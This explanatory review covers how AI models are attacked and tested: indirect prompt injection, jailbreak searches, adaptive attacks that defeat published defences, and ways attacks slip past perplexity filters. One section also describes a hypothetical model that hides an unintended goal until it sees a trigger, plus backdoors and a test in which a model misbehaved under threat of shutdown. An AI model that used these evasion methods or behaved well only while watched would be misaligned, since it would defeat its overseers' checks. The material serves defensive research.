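Some attackers never prompt the model directly. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or image that someone else's AI system may later read, for example when its user asks for a summary.

Attackers have used planted instructions in real operations. Google found them in FRUITSHELL, publicly available malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its code contains prompts intended to stop AI security tools from detecting or analysing it.

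Many chatbot users are exposed to this kind of attack. In the UK survey, 39% of those who used chatbots at work had uploaded material they hadn't created, and about 24% had connected a chatbot to other programs, such as email or a calendar. About 12% had done both, which is the riskiest combination because instructions in a file could then lead the chatbot to act on the user's accounts. These figures describe opportunities for attack, and Grosse and Ebert cite recent findings that actual exploits are rare, though they warn that the consequences could be serious.

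Planted instructions also change what counts as a realistic input. Text hidden in a file doesn't have to be typed or pasted like a chat message, and the victim may never see it. An attacker can make it as long or strange as necessary, so the argument that no user would write it is much weaker here.

### The attacks that nobody records

All this evidence is subject to survivorship bias. An attack appears in a threat report only if it left a trace, somebody noticed it, and the company chose to publish it, so conclusions drawn from these reports may not hold for the attacks missing from them.

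Catching attackers can depend on luck. While asking Gemini for help with a script, the Iranian group pasted in the encryption key and the address of the server that controlled its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign. A more careful group with the same cover story might still be undetected.

Published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They illustrate what attackers can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often attackers do it.

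Only one of the misuse cases in that report involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The report doesn't establish whether this is because the safeguards on those models kept attackers out, because attackers found the cheaper models good enough, or because they misused the stronger ones without being caught.

Companies also see little of what happens outside their own services. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no log with any provider. The people best able to run a string search have the hardware and know how to use a model's weights, so they can do much of their work in private and send a closed chatbot only the finished attack.

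Reports probably miss some types of attack more than others. Public jailbreaks are easy to find because everyone has the text. Plausible cover stories are harder to find, so the reports may well understate how many attackers use them. This gives developers a reason to include many fluent cover stories in their tests, even though only a handful of cases have been published.

The attacks on record also depend on the defences in place at the time. Attackers tend to use the easiest method that still works, so logs from a period when copied prompts worked will be full of them. Those logs are much weaker evidence of what the same people would do if copied prompts stopped working.

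## Should testing assume the attackers seen so far or the worst possible one?

Developers who test a model only with attacks from past logs are assuming that attackers won't change their methods, but if they test against the strongest attacker imaginable, they may spend months on attacks that nobody will try. Researchers argued about this choice for years before ChatGPT, mostly in relation to programs that label pictures.

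### Small changes to pictures

In the early 2010s, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change a picture so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet an image classifier would no longer label it correctly. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Many papers proposed defences, and many of those presented the mistakes as a security problem.

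*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed these papers and found that well over fifty used much the same threat model. In this model, the attacker receives a random picture x and may add any change δ of size at most ε. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker searches for the δ that most increases the classifier's error, and researchers score the defence by how often the classifier still labels x + δ correctly.

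Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers were bound by these rules. They sorted attackers by how freely they can choose an input and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Change a given input but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
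| Supply any input that doesn't look suspicious | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Supply any input that carries certain content | Sending spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping, so pirates can make large, obvious changes to the video. Attackers sometimes benefit from hidden changes, which are easier to deny and may work for longer. But Gilmer and colleagues found no product for which an attack had to be invisible.

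The most popular example in the papers was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car would misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows signs over. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to real deployments.

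The size limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it usually counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a classifier of handwritten digits. When they changed only the background, with no limit on how much, the defence failed every time. When they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, they typically needed about six tries to cause an error. A defence could therefore have the best score under the standard rules and still fail against an attacker with almost no skill.

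An attacker could even change nothing and wait for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake. Many of the defences made classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures, which made this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument in a separate passage. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it, and reuse it against other models. He also thought it was usually wrong to assume that attackers are either never present or always present. In one comparison he worked on, a hardened classifier was better than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

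### Attackers who guess

A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most strongly push a model towards a chosen output, and computing one normally requires the model's weights. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use much simpler tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

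Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the ones the researchers examined more closely used decades-old tricks.

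However, the sample of 9,000 wouldn't have included an optimised page that fooled the detector completely, because that page would have received a confident "safe" rating.

Apruzzese and colleagues also think researchers do a poor job of measuring how much effort an attack takes. Papers usually count queries, the inputs an attacker sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team and the third-placed team both relied on what they knew about phishing. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so an attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

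Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. They want threat models to include both, because attackers look for the approach that takes the least money and effort, and defenders have to deal with the most likely threats first.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Outsiders can't normally read such a model's weights or send it test queries, so the practical attacks are simple changes to network traffic that the attacker makes without seeing how the model responds.

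In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't require the model's weights.

About half of the survey respondents either allowed no queries (36%) or set no limit on them (16%). Only 5% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, the number of queries that most of the black-box attacks the researchers compared needed. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where the owner sets no limit, so this mismatch is less serious than the 5% figure suggests. The survey also left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about public chatbots, which anyone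 can query.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked when a company should pay for a robust model, one trained to resist adversarial examples. Such training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and robust training lowers accuracy by z. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes are equally bad, the two models perform equally well when z = pA.

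If 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacks, an ordinary model that is 95% accurate on normal inputs makes 495 mistakes on those inputs and fails on all 100 attacks, for a total of 595. A robust model makes the same number of mistakes if it is 94.05% accurate across all inputs. Even before counting the cost of training, the robust model is worth building only if that training lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

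Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should try other measures first. A company can require a credit card before anyone uses the model, have people check a random sample of its decisions, or retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working.

The result depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is the better choice under the same formula as long as it is more than about 86% accurate. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference can be even greater, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

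The formula also treats p as fixed. But if every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, attackers have a reason to send more of them. The share of attacks in last year's traffic may therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

### The same argument about chatbots

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers overlaid the instructions on an image. The team notes that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than optimised suffixes.

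Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm someone could suffer and working backwards to what could cause it. A chatbot is usually part of a larger product with filters, databases and other software, and an attacker can target any of them. In one operation, the team combined several hand-written prompts to get private user data out of a product. Testing the model alone or searching for the best adversarial suffix could have missed this.

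Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models, also want researchers to prioritize what real attackers might do. They think the many conference papers on red teaming, as a whole, don't focus on the right problems.

However, a realistic attacker can be stronger than the one a test assumes. Wang and colleagues criticise chatbot research for focusing on single messages, when real attackers can hold a conversation. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. Single-message attacks are also easier to filter, and developers can often quickly patch the ones that are harder to filter.

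Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that someone attacking a closed chatbot can make unlimited queries without trying to hide what they are doing, because the owner can ban users and fix weaknesses. For open models, they would assume a more capable attacker than most studies do, because someone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Retraining is easier than a gradient-based attack, so a study that lets the attacker compute gradients but not retrain the model excludes the easier option.

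### Attackers who adapt

The main argument for testing against a stronger attacker is that the developer of a released model usually has to move first. Attackers can then study the defence and look for whatever it misses. If attackers instead settle on a method first, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, the developer can collect examples and train a model to handle them.

Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed because they were tested against existing attacks rather than attacks adapted to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and got past seven of them. Many defences had made gradients useless to the standard attack without removing the classifier's errors, and the researchers found those errors again by adapting the attack to the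 defence. They concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem with language models. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Some defences added warnings to the prompt, while others trained the model on known attacks, used a separate filter, or relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

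Most of the original tests had used a fixed list of old attacks or a standard search program that ignored the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and adjusted a method for each defence. Their programs repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the more promising attempts. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the new ones.

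These rates don't predict how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. When they attacked filters, their search program also had access to the filter's confidence scores, which outsiders often don't have.

But the contest participants found successful attacks in every scenario with only limited information about the systems. On a selected subset, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% figure combines the results of a large group, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program. Still, a public chatbot also faces a large group, and once one person finds a successful attack, it can spread.

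Testing against a strong attacker is different from testing with gibberish, because many of the successful attacks were fluent. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based searches unreliable on language models and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Some of the resulting attacks looked so much like ordinary instructions that a filter couldn't have caught them without also blocking many harmless messages.

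The success rate of a strong search is a lower bound on how vulnerable a defence is. If the search succeeds 60% of the time, the best possible attack must succeed at least that often. A search that finds nothing gives almost no information about the best possible attack, since a better search might succeed. Nasr and colleagues write that such a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Whether or not a search succeeds, its result doesn't show how many people will attack.

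### Optimising without gradients

Attackers can optimise without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies a detector in commercial use. Its main attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries various changes and keeps the one that works best. In response to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, the paper considers a hypothetical attacker who makes the changes at random instead. Security testers have long used this kind of trial and error, called fuzzing, to find bugs in ordinary software.

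Both attackers are running a search, but one can use gradients to find the important places to change. Trying more changes at each step brought only limited gains in the study, because the gradient had already identified those places. An attacker who picked places at random would probably need many more attempts.

The response describes a possible attacker, not a documented one. But it shows that the absence of gradients from incident reports is weak evidence that attackers never optimise, because an attacker who tried a thousand random variations and used the best one would leave a file that looked much like any other altered file.

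How much this matters depends on how many queries the attacker's search takes. According to Nasr and colleagues, the standard search for a suffix of about 20 word fragments takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The owner of a closed chatbot has a good chance of noticing that many queries, unless the attacker runs the search on an open model instead.

Searches that use a language model to suggest new wordings should become easier to run as models improve. Nasr and colleagues used one to propose changes to their attacks. A better model would presumably propose better changes, and the person running the search would need less skill. The state-backed groups that now use teams of AI agents already have most of what they would need to run such a search.

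Attackers' preference for low-effort methods justifies concentrating on simple attacks only while those attacks work. Bullwinkel and colleagues say high-effort attacks are rare because most models are easy to jailbreak. A developer who blocks the easy jailbreaks should expect some attackers to give up and others to try harder.

### A failure that waits for a signal

Some researchers worry about worst cases even without an outside attacker, because a model might behave well on every ordinary input and badly only when it encounters a rare signal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this kind of failure in a 2019 post on worst-case guarantees.

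Suppose training has given a model a goal that its developers didn't intend. If the model can tell that they would correct it, it may behave well while it might be under test. It could wait for evidence that the test is over, such as news of an event that the testers couldn't have faked. Testing the model on a million ordinary messages then wouldn't expose the goal, because none of them would contain that evidence.

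Past frequency is a particularly bad guide here. News of a future event appears in no conversation today but could appear in thousands next year. Many copies of the model might also start misbehaving at about the same time, whereas most failures in chat logs affect one user at a time.

The argument also gives developers a reason to care about strange inputs. If an optimised string triggers the same behaviour as the real signal, developers learn that the behaviour exists, even though no user would ever send that string.

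However, a search might not find such a string. Search programs make progress because some failed attempts come closer than others. If the model responds only to one exact password, an attempt with a single wrong character may look no better than a random one. Developers would then need another method, such as studying the model's internal workings.

This argument concerns what testing could miss and isn't evidence that any released model has such a goal. But a simpler version of the problem is well established. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model or its training data so that a chosen pattern triggers a chosen output. Grosse and colleagues found that 48% of their respondents further trained models made by others. A company that does this could inherit a backdoor even if it has checked all its own data.

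### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Gilmer and colleagues accept that errors found by optimisation are still errors and worth removing where possible. Apruzzese and colleagues ended a talk on their paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they studied were possible against some systems in use. Wang and colleagues think white-box tests may help a developer strengthen a model before releasing it as a closed service.

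Raff and colleagues go further for antivirus software. They consider robust training one of the only workable options there, because anyone can buy a copy and reverse-engineer it.

Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also say people are still better than automated searches at finding attacks, and urge companies to keep using human testers.

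People still disagree about how quickly attackers change their methods when a defence blocks the old ones. The evidence suggests that they quickly reword blocked requests. The hacking group that Gemini refused came back with a story about a contest, and small edits made many forum jailbreaks work again in 2023. It is less clear how many attackers would switch to methods that take real money or skill. Companies could find out by comparing attacks on their services before and after they introduce a new safeguard, provided they can detect the new attacks.

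People also disagree because they want different things from a test. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a developer can justifiably call a defence robust, and one attack that reliably gets through is enough to disprove that claim. A company with a month to reduce harm may want to know how many bad outcomes the defence will prevent. A filter that stops every copied jailbreak but doesn't stop skilled attackers would fail Nasr and colleagues' test, but may still be well worth installing.

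Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the same harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get it. A company that agrees might spend less on testing against attackers of any strength and more on testing how its model responds to people like the man who asked about salt.

Other researchers mainly want to understand how models work. Goodfellow and two colleagues originally intended small changes to pictures as a toy problem that was easy to score and might lead to more general solutions. Gilmer and colleagues say the solutions didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Such research can still be good science, but in their view researchers shouldn't present it as security work unless they can name a system it would protect.

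A fixed list of old jailbreaks, which many developers still use, serves none of these goals well. It doesn't adapt to the defence or reflect how often people send each jailbreak.

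## Can the naturalness of an input be measured?

Developers need a way to recognise messages that people might really send if they want to test a model on them. A search program that tries thousands of inputs also needs a score it can compute automatically, and the usual choice is perplexity.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. The perplexity of a text with n words depends on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the words that actually appear:

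perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives four words the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. The inverses are 5, 10, 4 and 20, which multiply to 4,000. The perplexity is the fourth root of 4,000, or about 8, so predicting this text is about as hard as guessing among eight equally likely words at each step. If each of the four words had a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be 10,000. Real models work with tokens instead of whole words, but the calculation is the same.

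A small typo can greatly raise a sentence's perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The extra letter raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does, even though typos are common in human writing.

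### Filters and false alarms

A perplexity filter blocks or flags any message whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests, so a request from the list could trigger the filter only if an attacker had added text to it. On five open models, the filter caught at least 99% of requests with an optimised suffix.

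Because perplexity is an average, a long fluent message can hide a short burst of gibberish. If 80 words have a perplexity of 8 and the next 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message scores only about 33. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a version that checks a message in chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk scores too high.

The filters also flagged many harmless messages. On a set of ordinary instructions, the simple version flagged about 6% and the version with chunks about 9%. Jain and colleagues call losing one harmless request in ten "untenable", and suggest sending flagged messages to further checks instead of discarding them.

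Even a much more lenient filter would wrongly flag many messages on a large service. One that passes 99.9% of real messages still flags a million in every billion. If a thousand of those billion messages contained an optimised suffix and the filter caught them all, only about one flagged message in a thousand would be an attack.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A programmer who pastes in an error log is therefore more likely to trigger a filter than someone asking for a poem.

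The threshold also depends on which model computes the score. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) used 5,000 harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M to find the perplexity that 90% of them stayed below. It was 245 for one model and 536 for another, so a message that scored 400 on both would count as normal only for the second.

Fluent attacks pass these filters easily. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a test of a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, 346 of which had succeeded. The detector flagged none of them for high perplexity at any of five thresholds.

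### A limit based on pairs of words

Perplexity can also define which attacks a test allows. Researchers had tested attacks ranging from gibberish to polite persuasion under different rules, so their success rates weren't comparable. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) set out to compare these attacks in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

The researchers first built a very simple language model based on N-grams, which are runs of N tokens, using runs of two. It estimates the probability of a token from how often it follows the previous one in a collection of about a trillion tokens, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. If "ice" appeared a million times and "cream" came next in 200,000 of them, "cream" would have a probability of 0.2 after "ice". The researchers added one to the count of every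 pair, because a count of zero would make the perplexity infinite.

The test slides a window of eight tokens along the message and computes its perplexity at each position. The message passes only if every window scores below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this number because 99.9% of windows from ordinary text fell below it. About 99.9% of the prompts in a separate set of instructions also passed.

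They also limit how much computation attackers can use. To compare attacks at the same amount of computation, they count the arithmetic operations each attack needs to produce a jailbreak, including those of any helper model. Their threat model also assumes that the developer gives the model a standing instruction to be safe.

Boreiko and colleagues preferred a table of word pairs to a neural language model for several reasons, although a neural model would predict text much better. The table gives a text the same score whichever model is under attack. Anyone can look up which pair made a score high and where that pair usually appears. Lookups are fast, and the table has no neural network for an attacker to fool. Longer runs of tokens worked less well than pairs because many of the runs in ordinary text never appeared in the collection.

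Testing attacks against the table also takes less computation. On 50 harmful requests to one model, the best attack succeeded 62% of the time against both the table and a filter that used the model's own perplexity, but getting past the second filter took about four and a half times as much computation. A researcher with limited computing power might therefore have given up and wrongly concluded that the second filter was safer.

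### What happened to the attacks

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. They then adapted each attack to search only candidates that met the perplexity limit. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack | How it searches | Original attack, no limit | Adapted attack, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Swaps tokens in a suffix at random and keeps swaps that help | 89% | 82% |
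| GCG | Uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Uses a language model to vary written jailbreaks | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Uses a language model to rewrite the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Builds a suffix out of likely next tokens | 10% | 10% |

When the researchers applied the limit without adapting the attacks, the ranking changed completely. PRS fell to zero and GCG to about 1%, while the more fluent attacks lost much less, leaving AutoDAN first at 16%. The original order returned once the researchers adapted the attacks, so a tester who skipped that step would have wrongly concluded that only fluent attacks matter.

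The attacks' success depended heavily on how well the researchers adapted them. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reported difficulty getting even the best attacks to succeed more than 40% of the time against safety-trained models. The researchers then improved their version of PRS after talking to its inventors, which probably explains much of the rise in success rates. Jain and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2023, when they found that adding a perplexity penalty to GCG soon made it no better than sending the harmful request alone.

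The attacks that met the limit still didn't read like ordinary writing. One suffix that passed includes the words "people mention place daily life The to you". Each pair of neighbouring words is fairly common, but nobody would write the whole phrase. The limit is loose enough that a run of words that each had a one-in-10,000 chance would pass comfortably. An 82% success rate under this limit therefore doesn't show that the models fail on text people might write.

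A stricter threshold would stop more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS could hardly get above a 25% success rate on one Llama model. On a real service, though, a filter that strict would also block 5% of ordinary messages, or 50 million in every billion.

The score also works less well in some other languages. The original limit rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. Boreiko and colleagues consider these results good for a table built from an officially English-only collection. But nearly half of the messages in WildChat weren't in English, so a score like this would label a lot of real traffic unnatural.

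Counting computation also has a gap, because an attacker can copy a jailbreak from a forum without computing anything, however much work went into finding it. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that developers will probably patch ready-made attacks quickly. Shen and colleagues found that this was not always true in 2023.

### Adding realism to the search

A search program can also include naturalness in the score it tries to improve. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) searched for six-token prompts that would make a Google chatbot reply unsafely. A safety classifier judged each reply, and they used its gradients to improve the prompt.

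The basic method produced mostly nonsense, so a second version added a realism penalty, which worsens a prompt's score when a language model assigns its tokens low probability. A weight sets how much realism counts compared with eliciting unsafe replies. Another version trained a language model to write the prompts, with a penalty for moving too far from its original weights.

Two of the researchers rated 50 prompts from each method for coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Prompts from the basic search averaged 1.7, those from the search with a realism penalty 2.3, and those from the trained prompt writer 2.9. Prompts from Perez and colleagues' 2022 reinforcement-learning method scored 5. The raters were judging their own methods, but they evidently didn't favor them.

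Perplexity improved more than the prompts themselves did. The penalty cut log perplexity from 11.2 to 7.9, compared with 4.6 for attacks written by people, but the prompts usually still had mistakes such as repeated words or words run together.

With the penalty, the share of prompts that were unique and drew an unsafe reply rose from 12% to 44%, and to 62% when the researchers also removed German words from the vocabulary. Wichers and colleagues think the penalty helped because it made the prompts more varied. The reinforcement-learning method reached 12%, and its coherent prompts were repetitive.

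In other cases, making prompts more realistic makes them less effective. *ASTPrompter* (2024) describes an attacker trained to find prompts that are both effective and low in perplexity, with one setting that controls the trade-off between the two. Testers who use such a method have to decide how much realism they want, and they can't use perplexity to make that decision.

A search can also exploit flaws in the measure of realism it is given. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes training a program to imitate users by rewarding it when a classifier labeled its conversations as real. If the researchers trained the classifier only once, the imitations could become easier to tell from real conversations, because the program had learned to exploit the classifier's flaws.

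Better wording may not be enough to make longer tests realistic either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that a tool for writing more realistic messages reduced unrealistic user behaviour, but the test's plot and the scenario's harmfulness still showed that the test was artificial.

### Why a realistic input can still be cherry-picked

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *An actually good realism constraint for honeypots using seeds*, an informal project proposal from April 2025, that researchers are measuring the wrong thing. A honeypot here is a test that gives a model a chance to misbehave. Roger wants to find inputs that would cause bad behaviour with benign users, and thinks an input can look completely realistic without being evidence that the model would behave badly with them.

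Roger's example is an AI agent that reads a log with millisecond timestamps. If the log has ten timestamps and the last three digits of each are effectively random, there are 10³⁰ possible versions of the log, and they all look equally real. Roger says he wouldn't be shocked if some carefully chosen timestamps made a model behave very badly, since tiny changes to pictures can fool image classifiers. A search program might find such a version, but no user would send it.

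Requiring inputs to be likely doesn't filter out timestamps chosen by a tester. Any particular set of ten timestamps has a probability of at most one in 10³⁰, including the sets in real logs. A strict minimum probability would therefore reject real inputs, while a looser one would let the chosen timestamps through along with all the others. Perplexity has the same problem, because the chosen digits are no more surprising than any other digits. The input is unrepresentative because of how the tester found it, and no score based on the text alone can detect that.

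Short prompts have this problem too. Roger showed an older language model some requests from a list of harmful prompts and measured the probability it assigned to another request from the list, which was around 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If a tester presents a prompt that looks just like the others on the list and makes a model fail, nobody can tell from the prompt whether such a failure would occur in a million uses.

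The first tests for *Propensity Inference* (2026) typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers kept changing the scenarios until some appeared. The paper accepts this as a way to show that a failure is possible, but warns that it undermines conclusions about why the model misbehaves. Suppose testers pick a scenario because a model misbehaved in it when threatened with shutdown. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat did not contribute to it, because almost any change to a hand-picked scenario makes it less extreme.

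### Counting seeds

Roger proposes limiting how selective the tester can be. The first step is to train a simulator, a language model that imitates the inputs of benign users. A language model writes by making random choices, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same text, so the seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on give a numbered list of simulated inputs.

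The tester may use only inputs from the first N seeds, where N is the number of inputs the model will receive in deployment. If the simulator is accurate, those N inputs are like a random sample of N real ones, and a failure should appear among them about as often as it would in real use.

If the model fails on a share q of benign inputs, the chance of at least one failure among N independent inputs, whether seeds or real inputs, is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance is about 1% for 10,000 inputs, 63% for a million, and almost 100% for ten million. A tester who finds a failure within the first 10,000 seeds has therefore either been lucky or found a problem more common than one in a million.

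A single failure gives only a rough estimate, though. If a tester tries the seeds in order and first sees a failure at number 10,000, the data are reasonably compatible with any rate from about one in 2,700 to one in 400,000. The tester also has to count repeated replies, because running each input a hundred times and reporting the worst answer gives the model a hundred chances to fail, while a user normally gives it one.

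This approach doesn't penalise an input for having precise timestamps, because simulated logs can contain timestamps as precise as real ones. But a tester who needs one exact combination out of 10³⁰ would have to try about 10³⁰ seeds to find it, far more than any deployment would justify.

The size of the permitted range matters, not the number of inputs the tester runs. If a tester has some way to guess which of a million seeds are promising and tries only 50, any failure still counts as one found among a million seeds.

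But a seed number gives no clue to the text it will produce, so a tester might have to run all million. Roger suggests splitting the seed to make the search easier. The tester picks one of 1,000 seeds for the first half of an input and one of 1,000 for the second half, which gives a million combinations. They can read the 1,000 openings, choose the most promising, and then read its 1,000 continuations, for a total of 2,000 pieces of text instead of a million. In the general version, the tester can switch seeds at any point, such as when the simulator is about to write a word that leads away from the intended topic.

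The million combinations aren't independent, however, because they share 1,000 openings. Suppose a model fails only after a kind of opening found in one of every 100,000 benign inputs. A million separate inputs would contain about ten such openings, but the 1,000 shared openings have only a 1% chance of including even one. A split search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a search of a million separate inputs that finds nothing.

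Roger would extend the method to whole conversations by letting the simulator write the user's messages and the real model write the replies. He also proposes a public contest to find the least cherry-picked input that causes a given failure, such as code with a security hole that the model doesn't mention. He expects people to be much better at this than language models.

### How good does the simulator have to be?

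The argument relies on the assumption that the simulator perfectly matches the inputs of benign users. Roger says this is "somewhat unrealistic, but it's probably fine". Later research on simulated users gives some reason for doubt.

*AutoSim* (2026) compares real people using a conversational search tool with a language model told to play them. The model averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for the people. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier could identify the real one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model to be terse or showing it real messages to copy barely narrowed the gap. Training the model closed it, which is encouraging for Roger's proposal to train a simulator rather than merely prompt one.

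Prompted simulators are also less varied than real people. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), which used WildChat, found that models told to behave in a certain way tended to settle into stereotyped conversations. This is a serious problem when searching for rare failures. If a model fails only on half-finished messages with pasted code, and the simulator writes these a tenth as often as real users do, searching a million seeds is like checking 100,000 real inputs. A simulator that writes them too often will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

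Checking the simulator for such errors would be difficult. Comparing a few thousand real and simulated messages can show whether average length or common topics match, but that is too small a sample to tell whether a kind of message that makes up one in a million real inputs is equally rare in the simulator. Messages that rare matter most for rare failures.

Roger intends the simulator to model benign users and leave out attackers, so even if it were perfect, the number of seeds searched wouldn't measure how easily a criminal could cause a failure.

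Nobody appears to have published a test of Roger's proposal as of December 2026. Later methods address the same worry differently. Anthropic researchers search over broad categories of request instead of exact wordings, so that a failure can't depend on one lucky phrasing. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations so that they don't need to simulate a user's opening messages, but this requires access to a company's private logs.

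## Does replaying real conversations predict failures better than hard prompts?

A company that keeps its users' conversations can replay them instead of inventing new ones with a simulator. It can have its next model answer the messages users sent to the current one, then count the bad replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested whether it predicts failures better than one of OpenAI's standard safety tests, which uses prompts that earlier models handled badly.

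### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
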